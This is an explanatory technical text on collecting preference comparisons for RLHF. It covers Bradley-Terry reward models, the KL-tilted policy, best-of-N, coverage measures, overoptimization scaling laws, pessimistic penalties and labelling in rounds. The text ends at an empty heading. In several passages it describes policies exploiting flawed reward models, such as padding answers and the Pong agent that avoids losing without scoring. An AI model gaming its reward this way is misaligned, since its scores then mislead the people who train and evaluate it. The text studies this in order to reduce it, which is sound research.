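# Collecting preference data for the regions a policy will reach after optimization

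## How preference data, reward models and KL-regularized optimization fit together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect preferences between pairs of answers. They fit a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The preferences concern answers from before this training, so the reward model extrapolates to some degree when it scores the different answers the language model produces afterwards.

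A language model is called a policy. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability pi(y | x) to every possible response y. The starting policy, or reference policy, pi_ref, is the model before preference optimization, and the optimized policy is the model afterward. The optimized policy's responses often make up the target region. A comparison consists of one prompt, two responses and a label recording which response someone preferred.

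*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to produce the starting policy. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K-1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the policy against it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Developers can repeat the cycle with comparisons from the newest policy, but Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with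 PPO.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A label is a yes-or-no fact about a pair, and the reward model has to turn many such facts into a score for each single response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward r(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y1 to y2 with probability

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = sigma(r(x, y1) - r(x, y2)),

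where sigma(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)). The reward gap is thus the log odds of the label. With no gap the label is a coin flip; a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Fitting works by maximum likelihood. Write y_w for the response the labeller preferred, y_l for the other, and r_hat for the reward model. Training minimizes

Loss(r_hat) = - average over comparisons of log sigma(r_hat(x, y_w) - r_hat(x, y_l)),

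which amounts to choosing the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable.

This loss averages over the pairs the developers labeled. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit by drawing the pairs from a distribution mu that the designer chooses. In the standard pipeline, mu draws both responses independently from pi_ref. The loss gives little weight to accuracy on responses that are rare under mu.

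The loss also depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the label probabilities nor the optimal policy. Comparisons therefore provide information about how far apart two responses' rewards are, but not about their absolute level. This information is noisy. For example, InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

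### From a reward model to the tilted policy

The next step trains the policy to score well while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(pi || pi_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from pi, of log [pi(y | x) / pi_ref(y | x)].

It is zero when the two policies coincide. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is to choose the policy pi that maximizes

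average of r_hat(x, y) over y drawn from pi - beta KL(pi || pi_ref),

averaged over prompts. The number beta > 0 sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Ouyang and colleagues included it to reduce overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls.

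This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

sum over y of pi(y) [r_hat(y) - beta log(pi(y)/pi_ref(y))].

Dividing by -beta turns the problem into minimizing

sum over y of pi(y) [log(pi(y)/pi_ref(y)) - r_hat(y)/beta].

Now define a candidate policy

pi_beta(y) = pi_ref(y) exp(r_hat(y)/beta) / Z, with Z = sum over y of pi_ref(y) exp(r_hat(y)/beta).

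Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log pi_beta(y) = log pi_ref(y) + r_hat(y)/beta - log Z, so the square bracket equals log(pi(y)/pi_beta(y)) - log Z. The quantity to minimize is therefore KL(pi || pi_beta) - log Z. Since log Z does not depend on pi, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same, the minimum is at pi = pi_beta.

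This pi_beta is the tilted policy. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the ratio of a response's probability under pi_beta to its probability under pi_ref by exp(1/beta), which is 7.4 at beta = 0.5 and 55 at beta = 0.25. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalized Bayesian update, with pi_ref as the prior and exp(r/beta) in place of the likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that as beta shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which pi_ref gives some probability. A response with probability zero under pi_ref keeps probability zero. The target region of an exact tilt therefore contains only responses that pi_ref can produce, though they may be so unlikely under pi_ref that nobody will ever sample one.

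Some developers cap the KL divergence at a set number of nats, called a KL budget, instead of penalizing it. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the solution has the same form as with a penalty, with beta set so that the divergence equals the budget. A smaller beta corresponds to a larger budget.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = beta log(pi_beta(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x)) + beta log Z(x). The last term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Much of the research on where to collect comparisons uses DPO, which depends on mu in the same way.

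Actual training only approximates the tilted policy. The difference can be seen when developers periodically reset pi_ref to the current policy and continue training. In theory, k successive tilts at strength beta equal a single tilt at beta/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and finds that it holds for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower beta. The tilted policy is therefore a good guide to roughly where optimization goes, but a poorer guide to what a particular training run does on the way.

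### Best-of-N sampling

There is a way to optimize against a reward model without training anything. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from pi_ref, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Larger N means more optimization, and the literature usually states how much by the figure

KL = log N - (N-1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from pi_ref is log N - (N-1)/N. To derive this, let u be the fraction of pi_ref's responses that score lower than a given response. Under pi_ref, u is uniform, so the density of u for the best of N draws, N u^(N-1), is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm under best-of-N sampling, which equals log N + (N-1) times the average of log u, and that last average is -1/N.

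The argument requires u to be continuous. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, in general, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The true divergence then cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N grows, while the formula increases without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that N draws rarely contain a repeat, which is usually true of long answers but not of answers to multiple-choice questions. Where the formula holds, each additional nat multiplies the required N by about 2.7.

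### Coverage, covariate shift and on-policy data

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the rule that generates the labels stays the same. Preference optimization causes this shift by design, since the labeller's taste is fixed while the responses that need scores move from pi_ref to pi_beta. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small prediction error under pi_ref does not by itself guarantee a good optimized policy, because the exponential tilt can magnify mild errors wherever the reward is large.

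Coverage is how well the distribution that supplied the comparisons represents the responses of another policy. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results. The strictest measure is the largest value of the ratio pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x) over all responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider a version restricted to policies within a given KL budget, and warn that the budget alone guarantees little. KL is an average of log ratios, so it can be small even when the ratio for one response is very large. Their calculation allows a ratio as large as exp(KL/pi(y | x)). For a response that makes up a tenth of the optimized policy's output, with a KL of 2 nats, that limit is exp(20), or nearly 500 million.

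A less strict measure is the average of the ratio over the optimized policy's own responses, written C. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that C limits how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. Let epsilon be the reward model's root-mean-square error under pi_ref. For any C of at least 16 and any method of picking responses, there is a problem on which the method falls short of a comparison policy whose average ratio is at most C, by at least sqrt(C) · epsilon / 4. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the whole distribution of the ratio instead of its average. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response from the policy of interest has a ratio of at least N, and it governs how often best-of-N sampling fails to find a response as good as that policy's.

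All of these measures assume that a label on one response carries no information about any other. Reward models do generalize across responses, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a measure that accounts for this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Coverage then depends on whether the labelled responses vary along the same feature directions as the target policy's responses. Formally, it is the smallest C for which C times the feature covariance under the sampling policy is at least the feature covariance under the target policy in every direction. This C can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio.

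On-policy data means comparisons between responses sampled from the policy being trained. Kim and colleagues use the term for a batch procedure that samples both responses of every pair from the current policy, collects labels, updates the policy, and samples the next batch from the updated policy. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that in reinforcement learning the term implies data from the latest version of the policy, but people who buy preference data often mean only that the responses came from the current family of models. Lambert adds that the need for such data is widely assumed but not well documented.

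### A worked example with normal rewards

Suppose that the reward model is perfect and that, for one prompt, the rewards of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their density is proportional to exp(-r^2/2), and tilting multiplies it by exp(r/beta). Completing the square gives a constant times exp(-(r - 1/beta)^2/2), so the tilted distribution is also normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean is 1/beta.

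*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives that, for any tilted distribution, KL equals the new mean reward divided by beta, minus log Z. Here log Z = 1/(2 beta^2), so KL = 1/beta^2 - 1/(2 beta^2) = 1/(2 beta^2). Mroueh's upper bound on the reward gain, sqrt(2 KL) for rewards with this spread, equals 1/beta, which is the gain this policy achieves, so no other policy could gain more at the same divergence.

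At beta = 0.5, the mean rises by 2 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 2 nats, and 2.3% of the starting policy's responses lie above the new mean. At beta = 0.25, the mean rises by 4 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 8 nats. Half of the optimized policy's responses lie above that mean, but only about 3 in 100,000 of the starting policy's responses do.

Suppose a project labels 50,000 comparisons, with all 100,000 responses drawn from pi_ref. At beta = 0.5, about 2,300 responses lie above the optimized policy's mean reward, and about 26 comparisons contain two of them. At beta = 0.25, only about three responses lie above the mean, and the chance that any comparison contains two of them is about 1 in 20,000. Those three will mostly have been compared with, and preferred to, average responses about 4 units worse. A response worth 4 is preferred to an average one 98% of the time,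 and a response worth 5 is preferred 99% of the time, so a handful of such labels cannot distinguish the two. Spending ten times as much on labelling would yield about thirty responses above the mean.

The coverage measures, worked out for the same example, show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Quantity in the normal example | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| N at which best-of-N has the same KL | 19 | about 8,100 |
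| Average probability ratio, C = exp(1/beta^2) | 55 | 8.9 million |
| Share of optimized responses with a ratio of 1,000 or more | 0.7% | 61% |
| Feature-level coverage, with the reward as the only feature | 1 | 1 |

Best-of-N gives nearly the same result as the tilt, with the best of 19 draws averaging about 1.84 and the best of 8,100 about 3.8. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error on the optimized policy's responses is at most sqrt(C) times epsilon, where C is the average ratio. With epsilon = 0.01, this allows an average error of 0.07 at beta = 0.5, which is harmless, and of 30 at beta = 0.25, which is far larger than the rewards themselves. This is a worst case, in which the errors are concentrated on the responses the tilt favors most.

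The last row of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Tilting shifts the mean without changing the variance, so by the feature-level measure the starting policy covers the optimized one perfectly at any beta. If the reward is linear in a known feature, labels from the middle of the distribution determine its slope, which still holds 4 standard deviations out. But if the slope changes somewhere beyond 3 standard deviations (say, because extra detail improves an answer until it becomes padding), the labels contain almost no evidence of the change. Whether plentiful labels from pi_ref are enough therefore depends on how the reward behaves in a region those labels barely cover.

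The example is more favourable than practice, because a real optimizer tilts the distribution by r_hat, including its errors. The responses it favours are therefore a mixture of good and overrated ones, in proportions that are unknown until someone labels them. The target region depends on the reward model, which in turn depends on the comparisons used to train it.

### The question and four answers

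Developers start with only the initial policy. Researchers have given four answers to the question of whether developers can still choose comparisons for the responses that the optimized policy will produce.

1. Label the starting policy's responses and limit optimization to what those labels can support, with a KL budget that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.
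2. Label in rounds, so that each batch of comparisons comes from the latest policy and the data follow the policy as it moves, which is the procedure that Kim and colleagues analyse.
3. Choose comparisons by optimal design, which means calculating in advance which pairs will most reduce the errors that matter for the optimized policy, an aim that Feng and colleagues pursue through the choice of mu.
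4. Keep the labels already collected and reweight them, so that responses the optimized policy will favour count for more in the fit, as Higuchi and colleagues do with weights that grow exponentially in the reward.

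## The case for labelling the starting policy's samples and limiting optimization

The simplest approach is to collect one batch of comparisons from the starting policy, fit the reward model once, and stop optimizing before the policy moves too far from the responses in that batch. Labellers finish in a single round, training never waits for them, and several training runs can share the same data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes gathering fresh feedback during training instead as costly and impractical in many settings.

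It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the reward model's score keeps rising during overoptimization. Developers need either a separate measure of true quality or a rule that sets the KL budget in advance.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of the turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons, optimized policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model.

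Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed one of two curves, depending on the method of optimization:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (a - b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a - b log d)

The constants a and b differ by method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It replaces the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4 and reports half the error of a quadratic fit.

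The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b - 1) for reinforcement learning. Both peaks are fairly flat. A developer who overshoots to twice the KL of the peak loses about 17% of the maximum gain with best-of-N and 8% with reinforcement learning. The whole gain disappears at 4 times the peak KL with best-of-N and 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. A stopping rule therefore only needs to be roughly right.

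Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, which b measures, mostly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the policy may learn to pad its answers. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

Other results from the same experiments make it hard to use the curves to decide when to stop optimizing. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit tuned for one method does not carry over to the other. An explicit KL penalty did no better than stopping early because the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy reached, though the researchers warn that this may be sensitive to training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons once helped substantially, but training on the same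 2,000 four times did not. More data improved results beyond that threshold, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. A developer with a gold model can fit the curves afterwards, but cannot use them to set a KL limit from the size of a dataset.

### A KL budget from the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues supplied such a formula in September 2026. In their model, every response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, so p represents how far labels carry over from one prompt to another. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever the method of fitting or optimization, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

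sigma sqrt(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the amount of data.

The KL step uses a general inequality. For any distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P || Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P describe the optimized policy's choices and Q the starting policy's, and let f be t times a response's reward above the mean, for some t > 0. The starting policy chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t^2 sigma^2/2. Dividing by t gives

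gain <= K/t + t sigma^2/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = sqrt(2K)/sigma, where it equals sigma sqrt(2K). Mroueh derived this limit, which holds even for a perfect reward model.

For the data step, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the mean. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected reward of the best labelled response that is admissible for the prompt. At most about 2pM labelled responses are admissible, and the best of n normal draws is on average no more than sigma sqrt(2 log n) above the mean. A careful version of this argument gives the bound sigma sqrt(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

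Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. They pick about sqrt(2M) responses, compare every pair among them, and choose from the top of the resulting ranking. When labels are noisy, they rank responses by the share of comparisons won. For large K and M, the gain approaches sigma sqrt(2 min(K, log(p sqrt(2M)))), which is within a factor of about sqrt(2) of the bound. They advise setting K near log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the labels and a larger one risks overoptimization.

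This advice gives only a rough limit on optimization. In the normal example, with 50,000 comparisons for a single prompt and p = 1, the bound stops growing at K = 11.5 nats, where it allows a gain of 4.8 standard deviations. The explicit construction stops improving at about 5.8 nats. It ranks 316 responses, the best of which averages about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The policy with beta = 0.25 is at 8 nats, between the two limits, so the theory does not establish whether the labels are sufficient for it. Across many prompts, p adds further uncertainty because developers cannot measure it directly. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 13.3 nats at p = 1, but 6.4 nats if each response suits one prompt in a thousand.

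The bound also marks where extra optimization stops helping, which is not quite where it starts to do harm. In this model, if the reward model scores each response at its expected reward given the labels, a larger budget never hurts, and the gain levels off. The declines Gao and colleagues measured come from reward models that score some responses higher than the evidence warrants.

### The experiment, and the price of doubling the gain

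To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter starting policy and grouped them into 300 separate pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They evaluated each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimization. They did this for best-of-N and for an approximation to the tilted policy that reweights the sampled responses.

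They then fitted a constant plus a multiple of a function of M, separately for each of four functions. The table gives each fit's R-squared, the share of the variation it explains, for the tilted policy. In the rows with noisy labels, the labels were sampled using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the gold model's scores, and about a third of them differ from the noiseless labels.

| Reward model and labels | sqrt(log M) | log M | sqrt(M) | M |
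|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-N gave nearly the same figures, including 0.992 for the smallest reward model with noiseless labels. Growth in proportion to M or sqrt(M) is clearly wrong, but log M is much harder to rule out. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured sqrt(log M) over log M for the two larger reward models but found no significant difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest one slightly better.

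This small difference in fit matters a great deal for extrapolation. If the gain is proportional to sqrt(log M), doubling it requires a new number of comparisons M' with

sqrt(log M') = 2 sqrt(log M), so log M' = 4 log M and M' = M^4.

If the gain is proportional to sqrt(log M), a project with 600 comparisons would need 600^4, or about 130 billion, to double it. If the gain is proportional to log M, the project would need 600^2, or 360,000. The two relationships are hard to distinguish in the experiment, because log M runs only from 6.4 to 12.6 and a square root is almost a straight line over so short a range. The doubling calculations also leave out the free constant in the fits. The experiment does show that the gain grows far more slowly than sqrt(M) across a 500-fold increase in data.

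It is a weaker test of the advice on K, because the researchers found the best strength of optimization by looking at the gold reward, which a developer working with human labels cannot do. For the four prompts they examined, the gold rewards were skewed rather than normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad responses, but the law in M still fitted well.

### How reward-model error grows with distance

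A stopping rule can also be based on the reward model's error instead of the number of labels. The normal example used a bound of this kind, sqrt(C) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on familiar responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version that also allows the prompts to change. Their bound replaces sqrt(C) with the chi-squared coverage coefficient, sqrt(1 + chi^2). The chi-squared divergence chi^2 is the average of (w - 1)^2 over the reward model's training data, where w is the probability of a prompt and response under the optimized policy divided by their probability in that data. When the prompts are the same in training and use, the coefficient equals sqrt(C).

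In the normal example, sqrt(C) = exp(1/(2 beta^2)) = exp(KL), so each additional nat of optimization multiplies the worst-case error by 2.7. Under standard assumptions, including that some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward, the reward model's root-mean-square error falls in proportion to 1/sqrt(M). K can therefore grow as half of log M without raising the worst-case error. If the unknown constants are ignored, that is 5.4 nats for 50,000 comparisons, close to the 5.8 nats at which the explicit construction of Aouad and colleagues stops improving. For normal rewards, the safe budget grows with the logarithm of the number of labels under both arguments, though they are quite different.

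The chi-squared bound has practical limits. Its mean squared error is measured against true rewards, which preference labels usually do not reveal, as Tang and colleagues point out. The coefficient is also at most the product of two factors, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the policy, and limiting optimization affects only the policy factor. A developer with a fixed batch can address changes in the prompts by training for robustness. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, reweight the examples in each training step toward the least favourable mixture within a set distance of the original data. Their reward models were more accurate on average on unfamiliar datasets, with the clearest gains on reasoning. But reweighting cannot add responses that the batch lacks.

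The same bound can also support collecting labels beyond the starting policy's samples. Tang and colleagues note that comparisons from closer to the optimized policy would reduce the coefficient, but they derive no rule for how many to collect.

### Pessimism: penalizing poorly covered responses

A single KL budget treats all departures from the starting policy alike. Pessimistic methods instead lower a response's estimated value more when the data provide less evidence about it, so the policy can move further where the evidence is good.

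Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood and form a confidence set, which contains all weights reasonably consistent with the labels. They then give each policy the lowest value that any weights in the set allow:

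pessimistic value = estimated value - (width of the confidence set) × (uncertainty about the policy's average features).

The uncertainty is large when the labelled pairs barely differed along the direction of the policy's features. If the data cover the best policy's features, the policy with the highest pessimistic value falls short of the best policy by an amount that shrinks as 1/sqrt(n), where n is the number of comparisons. Ordinary maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic choice improves steadily as n grows.

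This confidence set is impractical for a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for leaving the starting policy in InstructGPT training serves as a rough substitute, and offer their analysis as a rationale for it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues disagree: they prove that a KL penalty is too weak for the purpose. They replace it with a chi-squared penalty, so that the objective is essentially

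average of r_hat over pi - beta × average over pi of [pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x)].

The chi-squared penalty applies to C, whose square root limits how far reward-model error can grow. Using it instead of a KL penalty has a large effect on rare responses. If the largest possible difference in reward is 10 times beta, a KL penalty allows the policy to multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(10), or 22,000, while the chi-squared penalty allows a factor of roughly 11.

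Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. The starting policy gives probability 1/2 to a safe response, which is worth 1/2. It gives probability 1/(2n) to each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and is worth 0. With n comparisons, for large n, there is a chance of about 13% that neither rare response appears in the data. The labels then don't show which rare response is good, and the reward model may give the wrong one the higher reward. If it does, a policy trained with a KL penalty and beta at or below 1/(2 log n) gives the worthless rare response at least as much probability as the safe one. With a chi-squared penalty and beta near 1/sqrt(n), the policy gives that response a probability of at most about 1/sqrt(n). Raising beta can fix the problem with the KL penalty in this small example, but Huang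 and colleagues also give a more elaborate one in which no value of beta works well with that penalty.

Their practical algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Its guarantee holds for all comparison policies at once, bounding the shortfall against each by a constant times sqrt(C/n), where C is specific to that policy. For DPO, the corresponding figure depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. In the normal example with 50,000 comparisons, sqrt(C/n) is 0.03 for the policy with beta = 0.5 and 13 for the policy with beta = 0.25, before multiplying by the constant, which can be large. The guarantee is therefore useful only for the policy closer to the starting one.

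Huang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. At a standard setting of beta = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the method won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With beta = 0.005 and four passes, the method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. In this test, pessimism greatly reduced the harm from excessive optimization but did not clearly improve the best result from the same labels. This fits the theory, since a penalty on unfamiliar responses keeps the policy away from bad ones but does not help it identify good ones.

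### What the data limit assumes about the choice of pairs

The strongest reason to settle for one batch would be proof that no other way of using the labels does much better. The bound of Aouad and colleagues does not prove this, because it covers only methods that choose pairs independently of the rewards. Those methods include sampling both responses from pi_ref, but not adaptive collection, where a developer uses earlier labels or a pilot reward model to decide what to label next. The researchers leave adaptive collection to future work.

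In their model, adaptive collection would help, but only to a limited extent. If labels are noiseless, a knockout tournament of M comparisons finds the best of M + 1 responses, because each comparison eliminates one. With 50,000 comparisons, the winner averages about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.9 for the best of the 316 responses in the fixed construction. The ceiling of 4.8 still applies, because labels collected before a response's first comparison carry no information about it, so the developer cannot pick newcomers that are better than average.

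That last step assumes that the rewards are independent, but the experiment shows that real reward models do not work this way. The responses used for evaluation all answered new prompts, and none had appeared in a comparison, so the reward models could rank them only because labels on some responses are informative about others. The number of labelled responses therefore no longer caps the gain. In the extreme case where the reward depends on one known feature, a handful of comparisons is enough to show whether more of the feature is better, and the gain is limited only by the KL bound of sigma sqrt(2K).

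The square-root-log law is therefore best understood as a well-fitting description of what happens when developers add more randomly chosen pairs from the starting policy. Under the law, developers who collect pairs this way would need 130 billion comparisons to double the gain they got from 600. Developers who choose pairs using what a reward model has already learned might need fewer.

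## The case for labelling the policy's own outputs in rounds

Developers can sample from the target region instead of predicting it. They can optimize the policy a little, label the responses it now produces, refit the reward model and repeat.

### The procedure

A typical version has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy, which is pi_ref in the first round.
2. Ask labellers which response in each pair is better.
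3. Fit a new reward model to these comparisons, usually together with those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a policy against the new reward model, and stop before its responses differ too much from those in the latest batch.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy, until the labelling budget runs out or quality stops improving.

The normal example illustrates how much labelling in rounds can change the data. At beta = 0.25, only about three of the 100,000 responses drawn from pi_ref had a reward above 4, the optimized policy's mean. If developers instead split the 50,000 comparisons into eight batches, and each round raises the policy's mean reward by half a standard deviation, the eighth batch comes from a policy with a mean of 3.5. About 3,900 of that batch's 12,500 responses have a reward above 4, and about 600 of its 6,250 comparisons are between two such responses. This assumes that every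 reward model is accurate enough to move the policy in the right direction.

Each of these rounds tilts the latest policy at beta = 2 and moves it only 1/8 of a nat. Eight such tilts equal a single tilt of pi_ref at beta = 0.25. Developers can also restart from pi_ref in every round and apply the full tilt with a better reward model. Restarting discards earlier policy training, but it also removes whatever the policy learned from errors in the earlier reward models.

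### From Atari games to weekly batches

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the loop continuously on simulated robots and Atari games, training the policy, collecting labels and fitting the reward model in parallel. Contractors provided labels by comparing video clips one to two seconds long. The researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. For this test, they kept the number of labels the same, at 700 for the robots and 5,500 for the games, and generated them from the true reward. Performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

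This was an easy test for labelling in rounds because the agents started as untrained networks, and clips of random play show little of what skilled play looks like. A language model, by contrast, is already fairly competent when preference optimization begins.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made the same comparison in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. In the online version, they kept collecting labels on samples from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training. In the offline version, they collected labels only on samples from the original model. With 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time according to the results table, or 71% according to the introduction. They preferred its summaries of news articles 65% of the time. When the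 task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough and the two versions performed about equally well.

The summarization results favour rounds, but they are noisy. The researchers warn that training runs varied considerably and that they could not afford to repeat them with human labels. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The researchers concluded that continuous labelling was too cumbersome and recommended collecting labels in batches.

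Anthropic labelled its policy's outputs in rounds for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which it attributed to a lack of data there. It trained the best policy it could, collected human comparisons of that policy's responses, added these to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, it collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once.

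In another test, two reward models learned from the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only comparisons from the early models, while the other used about 15,000 each from the early models, from models that returned the best of several samples, and from policies trained in previous rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is good evidence that it matters which models' outputs are labelled, not just how many. However, there was only one policy run for each dataset, and the two runs used different prompts because each took them from its own comparisons.

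For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons using the latest one, because reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly on unfamiliar responses. It kept the pairs varied by sampling the two responses from different model variants at different temperatures. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the weekly cycle as typical of Anthropic and Meta.

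Using only recent data also caused a problem for Llama 2. Meta trained the third version on only the best samples from the second, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used all available comparisons to train the reward model, but only the latest batches for DPO.

### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

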